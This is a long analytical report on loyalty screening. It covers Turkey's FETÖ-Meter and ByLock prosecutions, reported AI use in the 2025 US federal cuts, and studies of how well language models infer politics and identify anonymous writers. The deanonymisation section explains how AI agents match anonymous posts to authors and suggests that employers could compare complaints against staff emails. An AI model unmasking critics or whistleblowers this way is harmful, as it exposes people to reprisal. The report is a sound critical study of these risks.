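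It is less clear whether the scores were used to select suspects or to justify removing people Yaycı's circle had already picked. One of the ten had worked in the unit for three months, copying names into the personnel database. He said that the lists gave ranks from before 2016 and included people who had died, and he concluded that they came from older lists drawn up by officers on trial in the earlier cases. Yaycı said he had started work on the system seven or eight years before the coup attempt. If the names came before the scores, the spreadsheet only made an existing list look like the result of a calculation.

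People could also overrule the result. Güven quotes another exiled journalist, Adem Yavuz Arslan, who claimed that the software had flagged both the sergeant who wrote it and a colonel, and that the navy expelled the sergeant but took the colonel off the list. Arslan also scored Yaycı on Yaycı's own criteria and got 5.8, well above the threshold for dismissal. Arslan is not neutral, but the criteria give points for success, staff work and relatives, so few admirals would probably score much less.

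Daily Sabah says in the system's favour that some of the officers it detected agreed to cooperate and helped uncover more infiltrators. According to one of the ten exiles, senior officers at the general staff's headquarters used beatings and electric shocks to obtain confessions and names. Another described a briefing at which Yaycı offered leniency to anyone who confessed. These accounts weaken that evidence, because an innocent man under such pressure may also confess and name others, and his confession would then count as a success for the system.

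### From a server to a list of names

Turkish authorities screened more people with the FETÖ-Meter than appeared on the ByLock lists, but the lists led to far more dismissals and arrests because they also included people outside the armed forces. *ByLock Prosecutions and the Right to Fair Trial in Turkey* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2024) reports that the authorities have purged or arrested over 90,000 people for supposedly using the app.

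ByLock appeared in the app stores in early 2014 and offered encrypted messages, calls and emails. New users chose a username and password and did not have to give a phone number or email address. Two people could talk only after each had added the other's username. In early 2016, some months before the coup attempt, Turkey's National Intelligence Organisation (MİT) gained access to the app's main server in Lithuania, and it has not explained how.

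The server held 215,092 accounts. Experts working for the Turkish authorities later pointed out that this was the number of registrations, not people. According to Boston Review, about 40,000 users were easy to identify because they had used their real names or revealed their identities in messages. The others had left little more than a username, and whoever ran the server had regularly deleted the connection records.

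Investigators therefore started with ByLock's internet addresses and established that it had used nine. Turkish law requires internet companies to store records of their customers' connections, so the investigators could search those records for any line in Turkey that had contacted one of the nine. They then matched each line to the subscriber who paid for it.

In November 2014 ByLock's administrator blocked many Turkish addresses, so users in Turkey had to use a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides where a connection comes from. After that, the records could show only people who had connected before the block or whose VPN had briefly failed. The method was therefore best at catching the least careful users and might miss a real conspirator who kept his VPN running.

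The total changed from one list to the next. An Istanbul indictment had put the number of identified users at 184,298, but the list that MİT gave to prosecutors in early 2017 contained almost 122,000 people, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Encrypted ByLock found on 122,000 FETÖ suspects' phones* (2017). An updated list of 24 March 2017 had 129,862 entries. Yalçınkaya's defence complained that some names on the first list were missing from later ones without explanation.

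The biggest known error came to light through the case of Emre İper, an accountant at *Cumhuriyet*, a secular newspaper that distrusted both Erdoğan and Gülen. Internet records showed his phone connecting to the ByLock server. Tuncay Beşikçi, a forensic specialist who had worked for police, prosecutors and defendants, examined the phone with colleagues and found no trace of ByLock. They found a music player called Freezy Music, which contained a line of code that contacted ByLock's server but exchanged no information with it. Its developer, Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), had put the same line into other apps, including one that calculated daily prayer times. Mustafa Yaman, a lawyer who said he had spoken against Gülen for thirty years, believes he spent six months in detention because he used the prayer app.

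In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock without their users' knowledge, as Bianet reported. These users were false positives, people flagged by a screening system for a trait they did not have. They made up about 9 percent of the March list. This counts only the errors the authorities admitted, so the true share was at least that high. Beşikçi was trying to prove that another 20,000 or so people were innocent, and if he was right about all of them, nearly a quarter of the list was wrong.

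He also learned that an Ankara prosecutor had worked out the connection between Freezy Music and ByLock more than a year earlier and kept quiet. ByLock was the only evidence in many cases, and according to Beşikçi the prosecutors were too frightened to say publicly that it was unreliable.

Beşikçi believes that Gülenists built both ByLock and the Mor Beyin apps, and that they planted the code deliberately to make real users hard to tell apart from innocent people. He therefore does not put most of the blame on the prosecutors. If he is right, the movement anticipated how the state would search for its members and corrupted the data in advance. Anyone who knows which digital records a government is looking for can try to make other people's devices or accounts produce them.

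### What each link can prove

Fox-IT (2017), a Dutch security firm, reviewed MİT's technical report on ByLock for a party to Turkish legal proceedings. The firm could not assess how MİT had identified users because it found too little detail in the report. It also found signs that someone had altered results or screenshots. In *Expert Witness Report on ByLock Investigation*, an early draft of the firm's own report, Pooters and Doekhie (2017) noted a database query whose stated row count did not match the rows on the screen.

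An account on the server proves only that somebody registered a username. ByLock did not verify identities, so anyone could have registered in a colleague's name. A connection record proves that a device on a certain line contacted a certain address, but not which program made the contact, which is how the prayer app caused so much trouble. The subscriber's name shows who pays for the line, but other people may use the subscriber's phone or wireless network. Mobile companies also often put many customers behind one shared internet address, so telling them apart requires records with very precise times and technical details.

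The logs also recorded impossible activity. One of the exiled navy officers said his records showed him online in ByLock for 96 hours without a break, which an expert told the court was impossible. Turkut and Yıldız report that the police files on individual users regularly include messages sent and emails deleted while the user was not logged in. Many of these files carry a note that they are intelligence and do not justify court proceedings.

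Examining the phone can sometimes help. Police reported finding no sign of ByLock on the phone of Taner Kılıç, who chaired Amnesty's Turkish branch, and according to Amnesty International's *Turkey*, four independent examinations had found none either. That is strong evidence in his favour. But a guilty person may have replaced his phone, and in Yalçınkaya's case the police never found the device he had supposedly used for the app.

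Messages are better evidence than any of this, because they can show who was writing and what about. The police produced a detailed report on Yalçınkaya's account in October 2020, more than three years after a court convicted him. The account had six contacts and had sent one message, in which he introduced himself by name. It had received one message, "Hello teacher", and some forwarded emails that praised the movement or criticised the government. This makes it fairly likely that he used ByLock, despite his denials, and that he moved in Gülenist circles, but it does not show that he was plotting anything.

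The government then argued that only members of the movement used ByLock, so using it proved membership. It had some evidence for this. MİT said it had decrypted about 15 million of the 17 million messages it recovered, and that almost all of them concerned the movement's business. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, including Gülen's private secretary and fifteen former police intelligence officers on trial for illegal phone tapping. IntaForensics, a British firm working for the Turkish justice ministry, noted that no users seemed to complain when the app disappeared from Google's store, which suggested a closed group.

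Fox-IT judged seven of MİT's nine arguments that only members of the movement used ByLock to be incorrect or questionable, and the other two insufficient. ByLock had been publicly available in app stores, with over 100,000 installations from Google's alone, and popular apps also encrypt or delete messages. MİT had claimed that practically all Google searches for "bylock" came from Turkey, but Pooters and Doekhie found that the word was more popular in Sweden, probably because of the well-known author Maj Bylock. Arrested members of the movement had confirmed that they used the app, but this did not show that nobody else used it.

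Neither side's experts seem to have seen the raw server data. Fox-IT worked from MİT's report and two versions of the app, and Turkut and Yıldız conclude that the government's experts had no access to the data either. From the public evidence, it seems very likely that the movement used ByLock heavily and that most active users had some connection with the movement. A connection that holds for most users is not enough to justify dismissing a particular person, and it does not apply to people whose phones contacted the server but who never used the app.

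Even a genuine ByLock user may have known nothing about the coup attempt. The app stopped working in February 2016, five months earlier, so nobody could have used it to coordinate forces during the attempt. Membership of the Gülen movement was a reason to look more closely at a general or an intelligence officer. It was a much weaker reason to suspect a schoolteacher, who could not have helped to seize the state and had probably joined for religion, friends or a job.

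Turkey was still arresting people over ByLock in January 2024, after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it in Yalçınkaya's case. The court reached the same conclusion about 239 more applications in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025).

Modern AI could have searched the messages much better. A language model can read 15 million messages quickly and separate the few that discuss stolen examination papers from the many that are only greetings, and defendants could have used it to look for messages that cleared them. It could not have established who was behind a username. The Turkish state also showed little interest in reading the messages. Turkut and Yıldız reviewed 118 indictments of supposed Gülenists, of which 78 relied on ByLock, and none included the content of a conversation. In September 2017, the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest court of appeal, had ruled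 that being on the network was enough to prove a link to the organisation, regardless of what the messages contained.

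## The US federal cuts of 2025 and the reported use of AI

The US government lost more than a tenth of its civilian staff in 2025. These cuts were less clearly a purge than Turkey's. Turkey's government had accused the people named in its decrees of links to terrorism, while President Donald Trump's administration mostly cited savings, efficiency or poor performance, and most of those who left resigned or retired. Several news reports, some better supported than others, said that officials were using AI to decide who should go, and one said they were using it to look for hostility to Trump.

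### How people left

In late January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent federal employees an email with the subject line "Fork in the Road". Anyone who agreed to resign could stop working and keep their pay until the end of September, an arrangement called deferred resignation. The email warned that those who stayed might lose their jobs. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, drove much of the cutting that followed.

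The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected figures from 22 large agencies. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), about 378,000 people left these agencies between January 2025 and early January 2026. The agencies hired 127,000, and their workforce shrank by nearly 256,000, or 11 percent.

| Route out | People | Share of exits |
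|---|---|---|
| Other resignations and retirements | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary contracts | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Transfers, deaths and other exits | 11,252 | 3.0% |
| Early retirement during layoffs or reorganisation | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Layoff | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement to avoid dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |

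Many of these people would have left in any year, but some who resigned probably did so because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

Probationary employees were the easiest to fire because they have few rights. They are usually in their first year or two in a post. In February 2025 OPM reportedly suggested that the Energy Department cite "performance reasons" when firing them, even if their records were good, according to a timeline by the Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group. An executive order in April required probationary employees to show that keeping them was in the public interest. GAO's *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and Reduced Staff Levels* (2026) explains that agencies may now consider whether a person's employment would advance the agency's "organizational goals", and that they no longer have to tell the person what was wrong with their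 work. In December OPM proposed to hear appeals itself and to limit them to a few grounds, including partisan discrimination. It said employees had no right of appeal until the rule was final.

Probationary staff left at only a somewhat higher rate than employees overall. At the 11 agencies GAO examined, 19 percent of probationary staff left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees. The gap was much wider at the Energy Department, where 34 percent of probationary staff left, compared with 19 percent of all employees.

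Few of the exits were formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force. Nearly all the layoffs in GAO's count were at the education, health and state departments. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* gives a higher figure of 10,436 layoffs, probably in large part because GAO's count leaves out the foreign aid agency, USAID. The administration all but closed USAID, and its staff fell from 4,895 to 258.

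### Reversals and the figures for 2026

In March 2025 the administration told a court that agencies had fired nearly 25,000 recently hired employees, far more than the 6,697 in GAO's table. Most of the difference is presumably people whom the agencies took back, and who then stayed or left by another route. Two federal judges had ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary staff, but higher courts suspended both orders. In September one of the judges ruled that OPM had lacked the authority to direct the firings, but he did not order the agencies to rehire anyone. The government's appeal was still pending in June 2026.

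A judge also paused layoffs at about 20 agencies, but the Supreme Court let them resume. The administration began another round during the October 2025 government shutdown, but a court stopped it and Congress then cancelled the layoff notices.

Agencies also reversed some firings without a court order, after finding that they needed people who worked on nuclear weapons, bird flu and tax. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted 26,511 times that the government abruptly fired people and then hired them back, some because of court orders, according to a news report that the blogger lambert reproduces in *Charted*. At least ten agencies also rehired people who had taken deferred resignation, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. This suggests that much of the cutting was careless. If the administration had studied each person's file, for loyalty or anything else,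 it would probably have noticed which employees worked on nuclear weapons.

The workforce has shrunk only slightly more in 2026. OPM's *Workforce Changes* put the net loss since Trump took office at 258,108 by September, with some Defense Department data missing, and the number of deferred resignations at 141,084. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports that people were leaving at about the usual rate and hiring was about a quarter below normal. Government lawyers were an exception, quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. About one in five government workers had left by late October, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026). That share is larger than the net loss because it does not subtract new hires.

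Heckman (2026) reports in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that OPM has disabled public access to two of its workforce dashboards while it reviews how much of the underlying data people could reach. This may make it harder for outsiders to follow what happens next.

### Selection by loyalty

The clearest evidence of selection by loyalty concerns small groups of named people. In January 2025 the acting attorney general fired more than a dozen officials who had worked on the criminal cases against Trump, telling them he could not trust them to carry out the president's agenda faithfully. The Justice Department then demanded a list of FBI staff who had worked on cases from the 2021 Capitol riot, and those staff had to fill in a questionnaire about their role. In July the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put about 140 employees on leave after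 they signed a public letter criticising its leadership.

In *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (2026), the political scientist David Lewis writes that Trump's allies planned to purge government lawyers they considered insufficiently loyal, and that Trump replaced lawyers who contested his reading of the law with others who would support it. Trump also removed leaders of the bodies that protect civil servants, which left the board that hears employees' appeals without the quorum it needed to decide cases. New rules such as Schedule Policy/Career would make more posts at-will.

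None of these removals needed AI. The prosecutors' work was on record, and the EPA employees had signed their names.

In early 2025 the political scientist Adam Bonica compared layoffs at federal agencies with a 2014 survey that asked federal executives which agencies leaned left or right. Moynihan's *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system* reports that agencies with a liberal reputation were much more likely to face layoffs, and that reputation was by far the strongest predictor Bonica tested.

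The expert survey dated from 2014, and the layoffs would have influenced experts' answers if they had been surveyed again afterwards. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, therefore asked three language models released before the layoffs which of two agencies people saw as more liberal. He compared all 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies and used the answers to score each agency. The scores correlated closely with the 2014 survey (0.80 to 0.90). They also predicted which agencies had undergone forced layoffs by May 2025, after controlling for budget and staff numbers.

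This is good evidence that the administration did not choose agencies only by size or cost. It is weaker evidence that loyalty guided the choice, because an agency's reputation depends partly on what it does. A president who wants fewer environmental rules would cut the EPA even if everyone there had voted for him. Wu makes no claim about causes, and his data cannot show which employees an agency chose to cut.

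If the cuts had removed Trump's opponents in large numbers, Democrats should have left more often than Republicans. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found no such difference in Gallup panel data, although Democrats and independents became much less satisfied with their jobs. The panel surveys about 20,000 American workers each quarter, but only about one in fifty American workers is a federal employee, so it may include only about 400 of them at a time. A sample of that size might reveal a very large partisan gap in departures, but it would miss the removal of a few hundred officials.

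Agencies also seem to have refilled only a minority of the posts. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) cites an analysis finding that, by June 2026, agencies had hired about 20,600 people into the kinds of jobs that deferred resignation had emptied. OPM disputed the findings, saying that around 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced, but the analysis's figures imply roughly the same share. Most of this programme therefore looks like an attempt to shrink the government rather than restaff it with supporters. It was expensive at first, with the government spending $9.5 billion in 2025 to pay employees not to work, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026).

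The word "purge" fits the dismissed prosecutors and some of the other lawyers well. It fits the closure of disliked agencies less clearly, and there is little evidence that it fits most of the 378,000 exits.

### Software for resignations and layoffs

The best-documented use of AI in the cuts was modest. DOGE staff at OPM used Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, to classify replies to the "Fork in the Road" email, according to materials seen by the magazine WIRED and described in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. Employees could accept the offer by replying "resign", so the model mainly helped count people who had volunteered to leave, and a keyword search could have done most of this.

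AutoRIF, short for "Automated Reduction in Force", is a decades-old Pentagon layoff program that had seen little recent use, according to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*. In February 2025 WIRED reported that DOGE engineers were changing its code. The privacy group EPIC noted that it was unclear whether the new version involved AI. That spring Reuters, in a story carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, cited four unnamed sources as saying that OPM had finished a faster web version. Three of them said its new name was the Workforce Reshaping Tool.

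OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025) very likely describes the program in the Reuters story, since the name and purpose match, though it does not mention AutoRIF. It states that the tool uses no AI and applies a fixed set of rules taken from the layoff regulations. A personnel officer uploads a list of employees, and the program ranks them by type of appointment, tenure, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. The data fields also include salary, job title and security clearance, but not messages, social media posts or party membership.

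If the description is accurate, the tool cannot screen for disloyalty. A hostile manager could still influence the result for political reasons, by giving someone a poor rating or by choosing which office to cut before anyone uploads the list, even though the program would apply the rules correctly.

Faster ranking could also spread errors faster. Raw Story reported that a former government personnel official told WIRED that staff must check the data by hand even when they use an automated system, and that employees may inspect the lists. In June 2025 former health department employees sued over layoffs they said relied on faulty records, including wrong performance ratings. The department had sent the layoff notices on 1 April, four weeks before OPM signed the privacy assessment, so the case is not evidence against the new tool.

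OPM planned to use the program for its own layoffs and to offer it to other agencies, but it is not known how many used it. Even if the program had drawn up the list for every layoff in GAO's table, it would have affected fewer than 2% of departures.

### The five-point emails

On 22 February 2025 OPM emailed federal employees asking them to list about five things they had done in the past week. Musk said on his social media site that he would treat silence as a resignation. Two days later, three unnamed sources said that the answers would go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical", according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Musk denied that a language model would read the answers, Baio reported in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*.

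The plan would have made practical sense. If a million employees replied and each answer took one minute to read, the replies would occupy more than 400 full-time readers for a week. A second email the following weekend made the task weekly at several departments, according to CBS News' *Second "what did you do last week" email goes out*. Officials could hardly have read all the replies closely without software, though they may not have read them at all.

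The sources described a plan, but it is unknown whether DOGE carried it out. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the replies would also have been a poor basis for formal layoffs, which require much more information about each employee's job. OPM ended the exercise in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers*.

According to the sources, the model was to judge whether jobs were necessary, which is different from judging loyalty. It could have learned little about anyone's politics from five lines about the previous week's meetings.

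### The report about the Environmental Protection Agency

Only one of these reports, published by Reuters in April 2025, directly concerns loyalty screening. *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cites two unnamed sources who said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The appointees also said that DOGE would look for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third source had heard much the same. One manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

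The three sources were describing what appointees had told managers. None is reported to have seen the software, a list of flagged employees or a dismissal based on such a list. Three accounts are stronger evidence than one, but all three people may have been repeating the same warning. Reuters could not confirm that the monitoring was taking place.

The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to Reuters' questions. After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it for the staffing decisions it made together with DOGE. The agency neither confirmed nor denied that AI was monitoring its staff. Its statement also does not rule out that DOGE scanned messages without the agency taking part, or that a scan produced names for officials to investigate by other means.

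Some later coverage dropped the uncertainty. Ivanova (2025), in *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, wrote that DOGE "has rolled out AI" and that the technology was already in use at the EPA. The article relied on the Reuters report and added no new evidence.

The claim is plausible. Employers can already search Teams messages with ordinary compliance software, and a language model could also distinguish a complaint about Trump from a routine message about one of his executive orders. But the appointees had a reason to exaggerate, because a rumour of monitoring can make employees careful even if nobody is reading their messages. Appointees probably gave the warning, but it is uncertain whether the scanning happened.

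Internal records could settle the question. GAO's two June 2026 reports do not, because they covered staff numbers and employment rules. In March 2025 the legal group Democracy Forward (2025) requested messages from 22 named government employees, most of them DOGE staff, that mentioned terms such as "large language model". The same month, a federal judge ordered DOGE to start handing over documents to another watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. That group had received none when Reuters published its report in April.

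## How accurately data can reveal political loyalty

If DOGE did scan messages at the Environmental Protection Agency for hostility to Trump, the scan could at best have shown which employees disliked him, not which would obstruct his policies. Software can predict party preference fairly well from what people post, and it can often identify who wrote an anonymous text. No published study seems to have tested whether it can identify officials who will sabotage a policy. Sabotage is probably rare, so most of the officials it flagged would be innocent, but a ruler might still use it.

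### Four kinds of disloyalty

Four hypothetical officials work in a tax office. Anna votes for the opposition but carries out every lawful instruction. Boris votes for the leader's party but detests the leader. Clara admires the leader but refuses an order to audit his critics because the law forbids it. David praises a lawful reform in meetings, then deliberately loses the files it depends on.

A ruler might call all four disloyal, but they leave different evidence. Anna's preference may show in her donations or the pages she follows, and Boris's dislike may show in his messages. Clara's refusal leaves no evidence until someone gives her the order, and she may not know beforehand what she will do. David's sabotage might show in work records, but he has good reason to keep his messages friendly.

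A program trained to tell opposition voters from government voters would flag Anna and might well pass the other three. More training of the same kind would only make its prediction about Anna more certain. The program would help find people like David only if opposition voters commit more sabotage than others, which someone would have to measure separately.

The same problem arose with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions to questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The reviewers refused to apply the results to staff screening, where examiners ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an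 unauthorised person. They found no agency with clear, settled criteria for judging the answers, and asking whether someone is loyal is even vaguer.

To train a program to recognize disloyalty itself, a government needs examples of disloyal officials. Proven saboteurs are scarce, so the obvious substitute is a list of people it has already dismissed. But such a list shows only whom earlier purgers chose. According to VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, Stalin's secret police had to fulfil plans for repression much as factory managers had to fulfil plans for output, and their superiors judged them on whether they met these quotas, called "limits". An officer short of his quota had a reason to find more enemies, and a program trained on his files would learn what sort of person he picked. A program trained on the Turkish navy's dismissals might learn to flag officers with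 good grades.

Such a program would probably score well when tested on other dismissals from the same purge, because the same habits produced both sets of files, so the test would not expose the fault. The files also list every undetected traitor as loyal, and they cannot show what the dismissed officials would have done if they had stayed.

### Guessing party from Likes and posts

The best-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. A Like is a click that shows approval of a page or post, and half of the volunteers had 68 or fewer. The researchers condensed the Likes into 100 underlying patterns and fitted a statistical model that predicted each person's traits from those patterns. Some of the clues were odd, such as liking Hello Kitty,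 which was linked to holding Democratic views.

The model scored 85 percent at telling Democrats from Republicans, meaning that, given one randomly chosen member of each party, it could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. Many readers have taken the score to mean that the model classified 85 percent of people correctly, but sorting people one by one is harder. If the model's scores for each party followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would sort about 77 percent of people correctly. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life even when they were wrong.

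A language model can infer political alignment with only a prompt, without the thousands of volunteers with known traits that that method needed. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models posts by 3,511 members of the site Debate.org who had stated their party. They also used posts by about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, leaving out comments from those two forums. The models had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

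The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both false flags and missed cases. Here random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect answers 1. On a single text GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 0.65 for Debate.org and 0.62 for Reddit, which is not much better than guessing. The results improved when the researchers combined each person's texts and counted only the answers the model was most confident about:

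| Texts used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| All of a person's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| All of a person's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Debate.org texts about religion (0.74) revealed their writers' political leanings almost as well as texts about politics did, while texts about sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less. Words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" raised the model's confidence. The model did no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident.

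Newer models would probably score higher, but no model can detect an opinion in text that contains no sign of it. Officials who hide their views would also be harder to classify than the people in this study, who had stated their party or argued for it in public. The forced choice between two parties is another problem for screening, because it assigns a party even to officials with no firm politics.

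### Irony, dialect and short texts

The sentence "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" could come from a supporter of the cut or, more likely, a sarcastic opponent. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, where they tested seven language models on 200 posts from an old American political forum. Given only the post, the models correctly identified the writer as left or right in 34 to 42.5 percent of cases. The models could apparently also answer "unknown", so a score below 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than chance.

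The researchers then gave the models a profile of each writer, which another program had compiled from his earlier posts. Accuracy rose to between 53.5 and 74 percent. Ten well-chosen earlier posts were enough for most of the gain. But the profile included an assessment of the writer's politics, so a model could become more accurate without interpreting the post itself. In a loyalty screening, software might interpret an official's new messages based on his old ones, even if he had changed his mind.

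*Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025) reports a plainer failure, in which a language model classified an ironic tweet about the German politician Armin Laschet as support. A human expert who knew the political context recognised it as an attack. Later models seem likely to make fewer such mistakes, as the paper predicted. Office jokes may remain difficult, because understanding them can depend on events missing from the data.

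Very short texts contain too little information for a program to judge. Most Reddit comments are only a few words long, so Lee and colleagues combined everything a user had written in one forum into a single text. A program judging a single chat message would presumably do worse.

Dialect has caused errors in older software. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere found that programs for detecting abusive language labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Detecting offensive language is different from detecting political views, and today's models are much better, but a government would need to check for the same fault before scoring messages from staff of different regions and backgrounds. Lee and colleagues tested only English posts in an American setting and caution that the clues may differ elsewhere.

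### Naming the writers of anonymous texts

Language models have made it much less safe for officials to criticise the government online under a false name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links and gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost one to four dollars.

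In a larger test, their software started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45 percent of the accounts it was looking for. An older method without language models found 0.1 percent. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the test had openly linked their accounts, so they had probably revealed more about themselves than someone who is trying to hide.

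By late 2026 the best models could often identify who wrote a text without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and asked who wrote them, without providing a list of candidates. It named the author of 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. It also gave the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent of those by users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When it stated a confidence of 25 percent or more in its answer about a recent public text, it was right 87 percent of the time.

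The method's accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, failed to name the writer of any of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. Accuracy was also lower for shorter texts. In a smaller set of private reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68 percent of full reviews but only 31 percent of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write.

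A government scientist who publishes and argues online is therefore very exposed, while a clerk who rarely posts is fairly safe from this method. But an employer also holds years of its staff's emails, and it could ask a model to compare an anonymous complaint with them. Neither study tested this, though it would probably be easier than searching the whole internet because the list of possible writers is short. A correct match would identify the writer but wouldn't show disloyalty, since the writer might be Clara, reporting an unlawful order.

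### Why most flagged officials would be loyal

Even a good test makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. How many depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of all the people screened who really are disloyal. Sensitivity is the share of disloyal people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of loyal people whom it leaves alone. Together they give the precision, the share of flagged people who really are disloyal:

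precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a government with 2,000,000 employees, roughly the size of the US federal civilian workforce, uses a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. If 1 percent of the employees, or 20,000 people, are disloyal, the test flags 18,000 of them. It also flags 10 percent of the 1,980,000 loyal employees, or 198,000 people. The test's precision is therefore 18,000 out of 216,000, or 8.3 percent, which means it flags eleven loyal people for every disloyal one.

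| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 18,000 | 198,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 19,800 | 198,000 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 18,000 | 19,800 | 47.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 19,800 | 19,800 | 50.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 180,000 | 180,000 | 50.0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 199,800 | 0.9% |

Flagging fewer loyal people by mistake improves the list far more than catching more of the disloyal, which hardly helps. A second test can also reduce these mistakes. If an equally accurate test were run on the 216,000 people on the first list, it would flag 16,200 disloyal and 19,800 loyal people, a precision of 45 percent. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and two programs that analyze the same messages would probably misclassify many of the same jokes.

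Studies of party preference avoid the problem because their samples are about half Democrats and half Republicans. A ruler who treats every opposition voter as disloyal also avoids it, but his list is very long. Suppose 40 percent of the 2,000,000 employees vote for the opposition, and a program classifies 80 percent of each side correctly. It flags 880,000 people, of whom 640,000, or 73 percent, vote for the opposition. Now suppose that 20,000 employees are saboteurs, that all of them vote for the opposition, and that the program flags them as often as other opposition voters. The list then includes 16,000 saboteurs, who make up 1.8 percent of the people on it, compared with 1 percent if names were drawn at random from all employees.

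Researchers can also easily misjudge how accurately software finds rare traits. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their method could keep 90 percent precision, while finding at least 9 percent of the matches, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find. That would require the software to wrongly match no more than about one account in a million, but they tested it on only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Finding no errors among 5,000 accounts cannot show that the error rate is that low. The true rate could plausibly be one in 2,000, which would reduce precision to about 2 percent. A government that tested a loyalty program on a few thousand staff could overestimate its accuracy for the same reason.

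### The polygraph comparison

The National Research Council calculated how a polygraph would perform on 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. With a sensitive setting, eight spies fail the test, along with 1,598 loyal employees, so only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a strict setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

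The reviewers concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening staff. They advised any agency that used it anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee. Investigators would then have to separate the eight spies from the 1,598 loyal employees by other means, because no more accurate test existed. Doctors can often order a better test after a worrying result from a cheap one, but governments usually have no better test for disloyalty.

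They did think the polygraph had some use as a deterrent and for getting confessions, if people believed it worked. The same could be true of loyalty software. They also warned that spies can train themselves to pass and that some honest people fail because they are nervous or feel under suspicion.

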